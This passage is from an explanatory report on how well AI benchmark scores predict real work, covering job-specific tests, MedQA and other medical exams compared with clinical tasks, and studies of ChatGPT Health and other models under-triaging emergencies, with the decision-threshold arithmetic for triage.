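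### Predicting performance at work

In Zhu's factor analysis, GDPval grouped with other work-like tests rather than with GPQA Diamond, though the evidence for those groups was weak. A test designed around a particular job might therefore predict GDPval scores better than a general benchmark would.

*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2026) introduced such tests for 43 of GDPval's occupations. A language model played a worker in each occupation and wrote requests whose answers would save the worker time, and a stronger model checked that the requests were realistic and answerable. Another model then compared each tested model's answers with those of a reference model. Scores on these tests had an average rank correlation of 0.67 with GDPval scores for the same occupations. They predicted GDPval scores at least as well as generic benchmarks in most comparisons,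 and seven of nine results were statistically significant.

This supports job-specific testing only moderately. Wan and colleagues tested just ten models, so the correlation for any one occupation is very uncertain. Only three of those models were among the seven in the original GDPval results.

It is also unclear whether knowledge of the occupation explains the prediction. Wan and colleagues made similar tests for separate work activities, and most ranked the models in much the same order. The tests may therefore predict GDPval partly because both have a judge pick the better answer to open-ended work requests. A shared format can raise a correlation, as Desai and colleagues found with other benchmarks. The models differed most on advising or instructing people and least on keeping records and checking things, so advice is a promising place to look for differences between models.

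*ORQA* (2026) and GDPval allow a rough comparison between models' professional knowledge and their work. *ORQA* tests whether models can identify the specific provision that answers a professional question. Accuracy on the questions for lawyers was only 42.2%, although models matched or beat lawyers in at least half of GDPval comparisons. On the questions for nurse practitioners, accuracy was 82.8%, but models' GDPval win rate was below 25%.

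A model may be able to draft a persuasive legal document without recalling the exact rule, especially if the reference files contain it. However, each occupation had only three to nine knowledge questions, so a few unusual ones could produce these gaps. The comparison is also between occupations, so it cannot show whether the models that know the most law do the best legal work.

In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) searched about 60,000 inexpensive test items from 19 benchmarks for the 100 that best predicted how models perform as agents. They did this for each of four agent benchmarks. Three involve software, and the fourth, GAIA, has questions that require searching the web and using tools. To test the predictions, they left out one of 14 models, chose the items using the other 13, and predicted the missing model's score. The average rank correlation between predicted and actual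 scores was 0.81, and the method picked the better of two models about 84% of the time.

About half of the candidate items came from MMLU and GPQA, but the method selected mostly items from other benchmarks. For SWT-Bench, in which agents write tests that expose software bugs, 95 of the 100 selected items came from one planning benchmark and two visual ones. Knowledge items may have been less useful because strong models answer most of them correctly.

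The items PACE chose to predict SWE-bench Verified were mostly visual puzzles and questions about web pages, which is hard to explain because SWE-bench Verified tasks involve only text. With 60,000 items and 14 models, many items will match the order of the models by chance. Lasso, a simpler method, reproduced the SWE-bench Verified ranking perfectly for the models it was fitted to, but its correlation for left-out models was only 0.15. PACE's correlation on the same test was 0.67, so its items have some predictive value. But the benchmarks PACE predicts reward finding an answer or producing working code, and items chosen to predict them may not predict which models give sound advice.

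## Medical exam scores and clinical work

Researchers have compared exam scores with performance on practical tasks more often in medicine than in any other field. The most direct comparison suggests that exam scores are a rough guide to which models will do better on clinical tasks, although many of the clinical tasks it used resemble exams. Other studies report that models score much lower on practical tasks than on exams, but the models' ranking could stay the same even if their scores fall.

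### MedQA and 702 clinical evaluations

In *Questioning Our Questions*, Kim and Yoon (2025) searched for studies from January 2023 to January 2025 that tested at least three language models on a medical task. They kept 168 of the 19,322 search results. These studies reported 702 scores, each for one model on one task, covering 85 models and 195 tasks.

They then collected the models' scores on nine medical benchmarks and six general ones. For each clinical task, they calculated how closely the models' ranking on the task matched their ranking on each benchmark. They gave more weight to tasks with more test cases.

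| Benchmark | What it tests | Rank correlation with clinical tasks |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical licensing exams | 0.588 |
| MMLU Medical Genetics | Genetics | 0.562 |
| MMLU Clinical Knowledge | Clinical facts | 0.542 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 0.540 |
| MedMCQA | Indian medical entrance exams | 0.539 |
| HumanEval | Writing short programs | 0.524 |
| MMLU | All 57 subjects | 0.518 |
| PubMedQA | Conclusions of research papers | 0.390 |
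| MMLU Anatomy | Anatomy | 0.297 |

MedQA was the best predictor of the fifteen, with a Kendall's tau of 0.52. If there were no ties, this means the model with the higher MedQA score also did better on the clinical task in about 76% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

However, tests of school mathematics and programming predicted clinical performance almost as well as MedQA. Neither contains any medicine, so much of MedQA's predictive power probably comes from general ability rather than medical knowledge. Kim and Yoon did not calculate how much MedQA improves a prediction that already uses a model's general scores.

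MMLU Anatomy, which is probably the closest of these tests to pure recall, was the weakest predictor. Its scores also agreed less with the other medical benchmarks than most of those did with one another, which Kim and Yoon attribute to its narrow content. The result therefore shows that this test is a poor way to choose a model for clinical work, not that knowing anatomy is useless there.

### Which clinical tasks MedQA predicted

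MedQA predicted some kinds of clinical task much better than others.

| Type of task | Rank correlation with MedQA | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 0.80 | 5 |
| Clinical knowledge | 0.70 | 25 |
| Diagnosis | 0.70 | 26 |
| Answering patients | 0.52 | 7 |
| Overall management | 0.48 | 14 |
| Extracting information from records | 0.28 | 13 |

The pattern is plausible because licensing exams test diagnosis and treatment heavily but do not require a candidate to explain a condition to a worried patient or plan a year of care. Overall management, which covers long-term decisions beyond diagnosis and treatment, is probably the closest of the six to a judgment task, and it has one of the lower correlations.

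These figures are less precise than they look, because each task had an average of only 3.6 models. Three models can come in only six different orders, so ρ for a single task can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, and two unrelated rankings will match perfectly one time in six. For unrelated rankings of *n* models, the standard deviation of ρ is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}}$$

or about 0.62 for 3.6 models. Averaging over 90 tasks reduces this to about 0.07, so the overall correlation is very unlikely to be chance. With the five treatment tasks, it is still about 0.28. The data therefore cannot show that MedQA predicts treatment better than it predicts answers to patients. The gap between clinical knowledge and information extraction is about twice its standard error, so it is more likely to be real.

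The results also varied by specialty, from 0.87 for orthopaedics and procedures to 0.38 for general internal medicine. The figure for emergency and critical care was 0.48, but it came from only eight tasks, so studies of triage are a better source on urgent cases.

### How clinical the evaluations were

Most of the evaluations that Kim and Yoon describe as real-world clinical performance did not involve clinical work, so to some extent the study shows that scores on one exam predict scores on another. Two thirds of the evaluations were multiple-choice. About 16% used questions from board exams, which doctors take to qualify in a specialty, and another 23% used quizzes. About a quarter tested clinical knowledge itself.

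The correlation was 0.76 for tasks based on board exams, 0.66 for quizzes, 0.58 for patients' frequently asked questions and 0.54 for vignettes. For a buyer interested in tasks closer to practice, 0.54 is probably a better estimate than 0.59, though a vignette is still a written case.

MedQA scores correlated almost as strongly with people's ratings of the models' answers (0.55) as with results on multiple-choice tasks (0.60). The multiple-choice format therefore does not seem to explain the result. If MedQA predicted only skill at choosing among options, its correlation with the ratings should have been much lower.

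Kim and Yoon also had to estimate many benchmark scores. They could not find about 42% of the medical scores and 41% of the general ones, so they predicted them from each model's scores on other benchmarks. When they tested this method on known scores they had hidden, the average error on medical benchmarks was about 2 points, which is small compared with the differences between strong and weak models. But a MedQA score estimated from other medical tests partly reflects those tests, so it is harder to tell which medical benchmark predicts best.

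Kim and Yoon also guessed some of the model versions, because studies of commercial models often did not give them. They assumed each study used the newest version available a few months before it was submitted or published. A wrong guess would pair one model's exam score with another's clinical results. Such errors, and tasks with as few as 20 cases, probably pulled the correlation toward zero.

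For the same reason, the gap between 0.59 and 0.79, the average correlation among medical benchmarks, is hard to interpret. Kim and Yoon take it as a sign that the benchmarks miss much of clinical competence, which may be true. But benchmark scores come from long tests of many models, while the clinical scores come from small, varied studies, so the correlation would probably be lower even if exams and clinical tasks measured the same ability.

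The study also combined the evaluations into a single clinical score for each of 59 models. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did best, often exceeding the average for doctors. But Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is hard to believe. Few comparisons linked the Llama model to the others, and Kim and Yoon advise caution about its score.

Their data include none of the reasoning models released in 2025, and exam scores have since moved closer together. In *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026), the four leading models all scored between 93.9% and 94.7% on MedQA, with overlapping confidence intervals. Even if MedQA scores still predict clinical performance across all models, they are of very little use for predicting which of these four would do best.

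### Lower scores on practical tasks

Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 39 medical benchmarks in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*. They classed 21 as tests of knowledge, 15 as tests of practice and three as a mix of both. Leading models scored 84% to 90% on exam-style questions but 45% to 69% on practical tasks. The review concludes that exam scores are "insufficient and misleading proxies for clinical readiness".

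The results support testing a model on practical tasks before using it with patients. But the two ranges come from separate studies, with different models and scoring methods. The practical range includes 46% on DiagnosisArena, a test of diagnosis, and 70% on MedAgentBench, in which models carry out tasks in a simulated record system. It also includes 60% on HealthBench, which is a share of the available points and does not mean that 40% of patients were failed. The review does not show whether models with higher exam scores did better on the practical tasks.

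The drop was even larger on a benchmark based on real clinical text. *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu et al., 2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks using health records, case reports and online consultations in nine languages. DeepSeek-R1 had scored 92 on questions from the US licensing exam but scored only 44.2 out of 100 on BRIDGE. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest score without worked examples in the prompt, at 44.8.

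The scores of 92 and 44.8 belong to different models, but *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (Medical Economics, 2026) reported them as the scores of a single model. The article also took 44.8, the BRIDGE total, to mean that the model handled fewer than half of the tasks. This is wrong because the total is an average of several measures, not all of which are shares of correct answers.

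The total also combines tasks with very different scores. When models were given no examples, the best score was 87.6 for deciding whether one statement follows from another, 70.9 for classifying text (such as predicting a disease from a patient's notes), 34.7 for summaries, and 9.9 for matching notes to standard medical codes. Wu and colleagues attribute the low coding scores to a lack of knowledge about the codes, which is a failure of recall rather than judgment.

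Models also did much better when the prompt included five worked examples. Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 43.8 to 55.5 and took first place, while DeepSeek-R1 rose from 44.2 to 51.4 and fell out of the top five. Five random examples cannot teach a model much medicine, but they can show it what kind of answer the task requires, so part of the original shortfall probably came from unclear instructions. A hospital would normally give a model clear instructions before relying on it.

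### Taking away the answer choices

Models score lower on practical tasks partly because these tasks don't come with a list of possible answers. Nananukul and Kejriwal measured this effect by giving twelve models the same 2,576 exam questions with and without answer choices. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether each free-text answer matched the official one. Without the choices, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and every model lost at least 23 points.

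Lucky guesses explain only a small part of this. If a model knows the answer to a share *k* of four-option questions and guesses blindly on the rest, its score is

$$k + \frac{1-k}{4}$$

A score of 82.3% then corresponds to knowing 76.4% of the answers, so removing blind guesses would lower the score by about 6 of the 31 points. Models must also be using the choices in other ways, such as ruling out implausible options or recognising an answer they would not have produced.

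Some questions also stop making sense without their choices. One asks for "the true statement" about a particular baby tooth, but many statements about it are true. Another asks for a tool used in gene editing. The official answer is CRISPR, so a different correct tool might be marked wrong. Scores dropped most on MedMCQA, the source of both questions, by about 36 points. They dropped by about 29 points on MedQA and 28 on MedBullets, a set of clinical cases for exam preparation. The human scores quoted in the study are all for multiple-choice questions, so it is unclear how much doctors' scores would drop without the choices.

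The judge itself seems to have been reliable. A veterinarian who reviewed 50 of its verdicts agreed with 49 and called the other borderline.

Nananukul and Kejriwal say that removing the choices reorders the ranking, but the order changed much less than the scores did.

| Model | With choices | Without choices | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.8% | 65.9% | 1st, unchanged |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 89.6% | 60.7% | 2nd, unchanged |
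| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.9% | 60.0% | 3rd, unchanged |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.6% | 58.9% | 4th, unchanged |
| MedGemma 27B | 86.1% | 48.5% | 5th to 8th |
| Mistral Large 3 | 84.9% | 57.1% | 6th to 5th |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.5% | 53.4% | 7th to 6th |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 83.3% | 46.5% | 8th to 9th |
| MedGemma 4B | 78.8% | 38.8% | 9th to 11th |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 77.4% | 49.9% | 10th to 7th |
| Ministral 8B | 72.6% | 41.2% | 11th to 10th |
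| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 30.1% | 12th, unchanged |

The squared differences in rank add up to 26, which gives a rank correlation of 0.91 (95% interval roughly 0.70 to 0.97). Scores can therefore drop by 31 points while the models stay in nearly the same order.

The changes in ranking that did occur could still affect which model a hospital chooses. MedGemma 27B, which Google trained for medical use, scored 8.7 points higher than GPT-OSS 20B with the answer choices but 1.4 points lower without them. Both models are small enough for a hospital to consider running on its own computers. The scores of the two MedGemma models fell more than any others when the choices were removed, perhaps because medical training had improved their performance on exam questions in particular.

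Models may also score well on exams because they have memorised the questions. To test this, the researchers showed each model only the answer choices and asked it to reconstruct the question. The strongest models succeeded about a quarter of the time. On average, models correctly answered 88.4% of the questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% of the others, so scores stayed high even on questions the models showed no sign of having seen. Many of the reconstructions may not have come from memorised questions. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed 120 successful ones and judged that a model could infer 107 of them from the choices and ordinary textbook knowledge.

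### Several decisions about one patient

As with agents' tasks, scores also fall when a model must get several steps right in a row, even if it is just as accurate at each step. If a patient's care takes five steps, and a model is right 90% of the time at each and its mistakes are independent, it gets all five right in about 59% of cases (0.9⁵).

*Large Language Model Performance on Multistep Clinical Cases* (Cha, Zhao and Zong, 2026) measured this effect with 189 cases from the Chinese medical licensing exam. Each case had two to four questions, often starting with diagnosis and moving on to treatment. A model passed a case only if it answered every question correctly. The researchers also calculated how many cases each model would pass if its mistakes were independent.

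| Model | Questions correct | Whole cases correct | Expected whole cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.9% | 79.9% | 76.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.6% | 76.2% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.8% | 71.4% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4o | 83.5% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

The observed and expected figures differ by at most 3.3 points, which could easily be chance with 189 cases. So the lower scores on whole cases come almost entirely from counting differently. The four models also ranked in the same order, and the gap between the best and worst grew from 6.4 points to 14.3. A small difference in exam scores can therefore correspond to a larger difference in how many patients a model handles without a mistake.

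Real care could be harder or easier for a model than the questions in this study. Cha and colleagues asked each question in a separate conversation, so a wrong diagnosis could not affect the model's choice of treatment. A model that worked through the whole case might build on its own mistake. It might also correct the mistake after a test result that did not fit, whereas the study counts that mistake as a failure. Some errors also matter more than others, since a missed heart attack does more harm than a poor choice of follow-up date.

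Scores can drop very sharply when a task has no answer choices and takes several steps. A model that answers 50.9% of questions correctly without choices would get two independent steps both right only 26% of the time. A low score on a realistic task therefore does not by itself show that a model has knowledge but lacks judgment.

### Whether the order changes

Two benchmarks from 2026 tested the same models on different kinds of medical task, so the models' rankings can be compared across tasks. Neither tested enough models to give a clear answer.

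In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave ten models Chinese-language questions at three levels. Their benchmark, Med Evidence Bench, scores the two open-ended levels by the share of points a model earns on physicians' criteria. A response with a safety-critical error scores zero.

| Level | Items | What the model receives | Range of scores |
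|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline knowledge | 319 | A multiple-choice question about a recommendation | 0.975–0.997 |
| Standard scenarios | 852 | A clinical question and the facts needed to answer it | 0.292–0.658 |
| Laboratory reports | 365 | A patient's full report, with no problem stated | 0.182–0.447 |

The laboratory level most resembles the waiting-room question about the woman on metformin, because the model has to identify the problem itself. For example, it may need to infer from routine blood results that a patient's liver could be badly scarred.

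On these reports, the models earned 77% of the points for identifying the relevant information, 37% for applying evidence to the patient, and only 16% for their recommendations. They earned 17% for matching the case to evidence, but those criteria required them to name a supporting source as well as state the right rule, so a doctor who gave good advice without citing a guideline would also lose points.

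Guideline knowledge scores could not predict how the models ranked on the other levels, because the best model answered only seven more of the 319 questions correctly than the worst. The scores had correlations of −0.18 and −0.40 with the two open-ended levels, but these mean very little because the knowledge scores were so close to the maximum. A harder knowledge test might have predicted the ranking better.

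Models' ranks on the standard scenarios also correlated only weakly with their ranks on laboratory reports, with a rank correlation of 0.19. OpenEvidence, a search tool for doctors, rose from seventh to first, while Qwen3.8-Max fell from third to ninth. But the 95% interval runs from −0.51 to 0.73, so the two rankings could be quite similar or nearly unrelated. Zhao and colleagues also used OpenEvidence through its website, unlike the other models.

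Response length may also have affected the rankings. When the researchers asked two of the models for longer answers, both scored higher, since a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. A model that writes concisely by default could rank low without being worse at medicine.

The other benchmark, *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), covers more tests and allows a similar check. It combines 30 medical benchmarks into two groups. One contains tasks with answers a program can check, including MedQA and medical calculations. The other contains open-ended tasks graded by language models, such as answering patients' questions and explaining a diagnosis. Each model receives a win rate in each group, based on how it compares with the other models.

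Ten models have published win rates in both groups, and their rankings in the two groups have a correlation of 0.24. The 95% interval is about −0.46 to 0.75, so the result is compatible with anything from a moderate negative correlation to a strong positive one.

The correlation also depends heavily on one model. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first of the ten on tasks with checkable answers but eighth on open-ended tasks. Without it, the correlation rises from 0.24 to 0.50. The choice of models matters too, since most of the ten were strong. Adding two weak models that came last on both kinds of task would raise the correlation from 0.24 to 0.56.

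The graders may also have affected the models' ranking. GPT-5 mini graded almost all the open-ended tasks, usually alongside a model from another company, and OpenAI models took three of the top four places. If GPT-5 mini gives higher scores to answers written in its own style, some of the disagreement between the rankings is due to style rather than medical ability. Warner and colleagues acknowledge that their suite tests safety very little, which NOHARM, a benchmark of harmful medical advice, measures more directly.

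Baichuan M3, a version of Qwen3 235B with additional medical training, gives some further evidence that exam-style and open-ended performance can change separately. The two models had almost the same win rate on tasks with checkable answers (0.598 for Baichuan and 0.603 for Qwen), but Baichuan was clearly ahead on open-ended tasks (0.568 to 0.516). The additional training may have improved its clinical reasoning or just taught it to write answers that the graders prefer.

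## Triage and the threshold for acting

Triage means deciding how urgently each patient needs care. *Under-triage* is rating a case as less urgent than it is, and *over-triage* is rating it as more urgent. As with the woman on metformin in the waiting room, knowing the most likely diagnosis is not enough to make the decision.

### When a small risk is enough

Suppose a patient can either go to the emergency department now or stay at home. Let *p* be the probability of an emergency, $C_1$ the cost of a needless visit and $C_2$ the cost of a missed emergency, counting harm as well as time and money. If the patient goes, the visit is needless with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is $(1-p)\,C_1$. If the patient stays at home, the expected cost is $p\,C_2$. Going is the better choice when

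$$(1-p)\,C_1 < p\,C_2$$

Adding $p\,C_1$ to both sides and dividing by $C_1 + C_2$ gives the threshold:

$$p > \frac{C_1}{C_1 + C_2}$$

If a missed emergency is 50 times as bad as a needless visit, the threshold for sending a patient to hospital is a 1/51 risk of an emergency, or about 2%. A model that estimates the risk at 10% should therefore advise a visit, even though it is right to call the case "probably harmless". Sending 100 such patients to hospital causes about 90 needless visits. Keeping them all at home misses about 10 emergencies, which is as bad as 500 needless visits. On an exam that gives a mark for the most likely diagnosis, the model would still be right in about 90 of the 100 cases.

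| How many times worse a missed emergency is | Threshold | Best choice at 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Stay at home |
| 5 | 17% | Stay at home |
| 10 | 9% | Go now |
| 50 | 2% | Go now |
| 100 | 1% | Go now |

Two doctors can therefore agree that the risk is 10% and still give different advice. Medical facts help estimate the downsides of each choice but don't fully determine which row applies. Someone who lives three hours from a hospital may reasonably accept a higher risk than someone who lives next door.

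Real triage usually has options in between, such as seeing a doctor tomorrow. If a needless emergency visit counts as 1 unit of harm, such an appointment might count as 0.2, a day's delay in a real emergency as 30, and staying at home in one as 50. The appointment is then the best choice only when the risk of an emergency is between about 1% and 2.6%. At 10%, it is better than staying at home but still clearly worse than going to the emergency department now, even though it may look like a safe compromise.

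### ChatGPT Health and four emergency vignettes

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested how well it judged urgency (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions. One gave only the patient's symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as blood results and oxygen levels. They ran all 60 versions under 16 conditions, varying the patient's race and sex, whether relatives played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced barriers to care such as cost or transport. This produced 960 responses.

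The prompt told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message, explain its answer in at most 150 words and choose one of four letters. Three physicians set the correct answers on the same scale, with very high agreement (0.90, where 1 is perfect). Half of the vignettes had one correct level, and the table covers these. The other half were edge cases in which two neighbouring levels were acceptable.

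| Correct level | Vignettes | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
| B: see a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| D: go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

ChatGPT Health did best in the middle of the triage scale and worst at the ends. It under-triaged 33 of the 64 emergency responses, telling the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. But the four emergency vignettes covered only two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood that mostly affects people with type 1 diabetes. ChatGPT Health under-triaged asthma in 28 of 32 responses and DKA in 5 of 32. The headline figure of 52% is therefore an average of two very different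 rates, 88% for asthma and 16% for DKA.

The researchers later added four textbook emergencies: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 responses. Counting these cases would lower the overall under-triage rate to 17%, so the rate depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers choose. Girish Nadkarni, one of the researchers, says in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026) that the errors came in more complicated cases with an "element of time", where the tool misjudged how long a patient could safely wait.

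### Answers that named the danger

ChatGPT Health often described the danger before advising the patient to wait. The asthma patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times, and the more detailed vignette included a slightly raised level of carbon dioxide. In one answer, ChatGPT Health called this "an early sign you're not ventilating well" but then described the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. Ramaswamy and colleagues quote several similar answers in their supplement. In one, ChatGPT Health wrote that the DKA patient's results fitted "early or mild" ketoacidosis but still recommended an appointment within 24 to 48 hours.

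These answers are probably in part failures to act on knowledge, but the DKA answers may also show a gap in knowledge. Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that DKA is an emergency by definition, even when mild, and suggest that ChatGPT Health confused it with ordinary high blood sugar. A model's knowledge of a condition can include its name and typical blood results but not how quickly it needs treatment, which a recall benchmark could test directly.

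Adding findings raised accuracy from 55% to 78% across the vignettes with one correct triage level, mostly because ChatGPT Health recommended fewer needless appointments. But it sent the DKA patient to the emergency department in all 16 responses based on symptoms alone, and in only 11 of 16 when it also had blood results that confirmed the diagnosis. Some of the answers that advised waiting cited normal potassium and creatinine (a measure of kidney function) as reassuring. Because each group had only 16 near-identical prompts, this is weak evidence that the normal results caused the advice to wait.

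Similarly, for a patient who had thoughts of suicide, a banner linking to a crisis line appeared with all 16 responses when the vignette gave only symptoms, but with none when it also included normal blood tests, which don't measure suicide risk. The banner appeared in only four of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, and not reliably in those with the highest risk.

### When relatives play down the symptoms

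In half of the conditions, the patient added that family or friends thought the symptoms were minor. Ramaswamy and colleagues counted how often ChatGPT Health's triage level differed from its level for the basic version of the same vignette. In edge cases, the level differed in 13.3% of responses with the comment and 3.3% without it. In the clearer urgent cases, the comment had no detectable effect. Race, sex and barriers to care also had no detectable effect, though the study was too small to rule out important differences.

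A relative's comment did affect recommendations in edge cases, but 30 of the 32 changed recommendations that followed such a comment were still acceptable to the physicians. Of all 40 changes, with or without the comment, 21 were toward less urgent care and 19 toward more urgent care. So the comment seems to have made the advice less stable rather than consistently less urgent.

A relative's opinion can be useful evidence if the relative has noticed something the patient hasn't. But a comment that merely calls the symptoms minor should hardly change the estimated risk, and it doesn't change how harmful a wrong decision would be. It should affect the decision only when the risk is already very close to the threshold, which may be why the changes appeared mainly in edge cases.

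### Objections from reviewers and OpenAI

In the peer review comments published with the study, one reviewer thought the prompts were unlike what a patient would write and suggested letting ChatGPT Health answer freely. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that a fixed format made the answers comparable, and confirmed that they had not tried any other wording. The same reviewer questioned the small number of emergency vignettes, so the researchers added the textbook cases. The reviewer also noted that if race, sex and the other changes barely affected the answers, the researchers had not really tested the tool 960 times. This matters most for the emergencies, where 64 responses come from two scenarios.

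Another reviewer expected people in a true emergency to call an ambulance rather than ask a chatbot. The researchers replied that some people will use the tool in an emergency because it is available at all hours and accepts urgent questions. They also argued that the test is easier than real use because real patients leave out details that the tidy vignettes include. That is plausible, but a model in a real conversation can also ask for missing details, so it could do better or worse than in the test.

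An OpenAI spokesperson made a similar point in Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Health Underestimates Medical Emergencies, Study Finds* (2026), saying that the study tested immediate decisions in a controlled setting, whereas follow-up questions in real use can change the assessment. In Pulse's *ChatGPT failed to spot over 50% of medical emergencies, study finds*, OpenAI welcomed independent research but said that the study did not reflect typical use and that the company continuously updates the model. Neither reply shows that follow-up questions would have led ChatGPT to send the asthma patient to hospital. The product has also changed since the test. CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* (2026) describes Health in ChatGPT, which OpenAI announced in July.

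### Does the answer format cause the errors?

*Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera, March 2026) tests the objection about forced answers. ChatGPT Health was not available in Australia, so the researchers tested five other models. They also replaced the original scenarios with 17 of their own, including one case each of asthma and DKA.

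All five models recommended emergency care for the DKA patient every time. For the asthma case, the researchers gave each model the same clinical details 50 times, requiring it to choose a letter in 25 runs and letting it answer freely in the other 25. Two language models then read the free answers and assigned each a letter.

| Model | Emergency care, forced letter | Emergency care, free text |
|---|---|---|
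| GPT-5.2 | 16% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% |

For three of the models, the forced letter seems to have caused almost all of the under-triage. Anyone who saw only their letters would have concluded that they could not recognise a dangerous asthma attack. This large effect came from one case. Across all 17 scenarios, accuracy rose much less, from 63.6% with the exam-style prompt to 70.1% with messages like those a patient might write.

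In October 2026, Fraile Navarro and colleagues revised the paper, gave it a narrower title and added a second experiment that complicates the findings of the first. This time they tested six models on the original 60 vignettes and varied the wording and the answer format separately. These are the results for the four emergency vignettes.

| Wording of the case | Answer format | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|
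| Original | Letter, with explanation and confidence | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Letter only | 21% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |

Here free text made under-triage more common. Removing the answer choices lowered every model's score on exam questions, but in triage it has sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. Fraile Navarro and colleagues therefore withdrew their general claim that natural conversation restores performance.

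Many of the free answers scored as under-triage were not as careless as that score makes them sound. A typical answer to the symptoms-only DKA case told the patient to check their glucose and ketones now, get medical care the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not take them. The two judging models had to reduce this plan to one letter and often chose C. None of the failed free answers received a letter below C. The researchers estimated from a keyword search that 60% of all free answers depended on information the model did not have, such as a test result.

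A conditional plan can be better than either lettered answer. If the patient has a meter at home, a reading takes minutes and may move the estimated risk well above or below the threshold. But the plan works only if the patient takes the reading and understands what to do next. People using a chatbot often misread its advice or leave out symptoms, and a test that stops after one message can't show whether these problems occur.

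The correct answers are also open to dispute. One clinician on the research team reviewed 23 responses, a sample chosen to include difficult cases, and rated 20 of them as safe. This clinician did not agree that the asthma patient clearly needed emergency care. The asthma vignettes account for 28 of ChatGPT Health's 33 emergency errors, so the headline error rate depends on a label the clinician disputed. Clinicians who agree on the facts of a case but disagree on where to send the patient may be using different thresholds.

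Fraile Navarro and colleagues also found that a relative's comment could greatly change a model's advice in a clear emergency. With the original prompts for the symptoms-only DKA case, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care in all 8 versions without the comment but in only 1 of 8 with it. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 16. The groups are small, but the difference for Claude is hard to attribute to chance, and it suggests that the stability Ramaswamy and colleagues found in clear cases does not extend to every model.

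### What each experiment can establish

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the actual product, ChatGPT Health, changing one detail of a vignette at a time. They found that in January 2026 it could identify signs of an emergency and still advise the patient to wait a day or more, and that a relative's comment could change its advice. The experiment covered two evolving emergencies and one style of prompt, so it cannot show how often the product under-triages emergencies in real use.

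The replication shows that measured under-triage can change greatly with the answer format. It cannot show that ChatGPT Health would have given better advice in free text, since the product may use different instructions and safeguards from the models that Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested. It also does not prove that the format alone caused the failures. The researchers collected a new answer for each format instead of scoring the same answer twice, so the advice may have changed along with the scoring. They acknowledge both limits.

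The 17% from the second experiment is also not directly comparable with ChatGPT Health's 52%, because the six models saw only the basic version of each vignette. On those versions, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of four emergencies, or 25%. Four answers are far too few to tell whether it did worse than the models.

### Separating the estimate from the decision

A wrong triage answer may come from a poor estimate of the risk, an unsuitable threshold or both. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes. Using the vignettes by Ramaswamy and colleagues, they tested six models, each at three levels of reasoning. In separate conversations, they asked each model for the probability that the patient needed emergency care, without mentioning costs or actions, and for a triage decision.

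They first checked whether the models gave higher probabilities to emergencies than to other cases. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen emergency gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.95 and 0.99.

A model can get high scores like these and still make terrible decisions. If it gives every emergency a 20% probability of being one and every other case 5%, it ranks the cases perfectly. But if it sends patients to hospital only when that probability is above 50%, it will miss every emergency.

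ChatGPT Health caught 48% of the emergencies and sent about 10% of the other patients to the emergency department needlessly. The other model families that Yamin and colleagues compared caught 94% to 100%, with false alarm rates of 12% to 28%, without any instruction about how to weigh missed emergencies against needless visits. Among the 64 emergencies and 512 other cases, ChatGPT Health missed 33 emergencies and caused about 51 needless visits. A model with the lowest detection rate and the highest false alarm rate found in the other families would miss about 4 and cause about 143. That model would be the better choice if missing an emergency is more than about three times as bad as a needless visit, and most people would probably put the ratio much higher.

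Yamin and colleagues then estimated which threshold best explained each model's decisions, given its own probabilities. If a model starts sending patients when its estimate reaches a level *t*, it behaves as though

$$\frac{C_2}{C_1} = \frac{1-t}{t}$$

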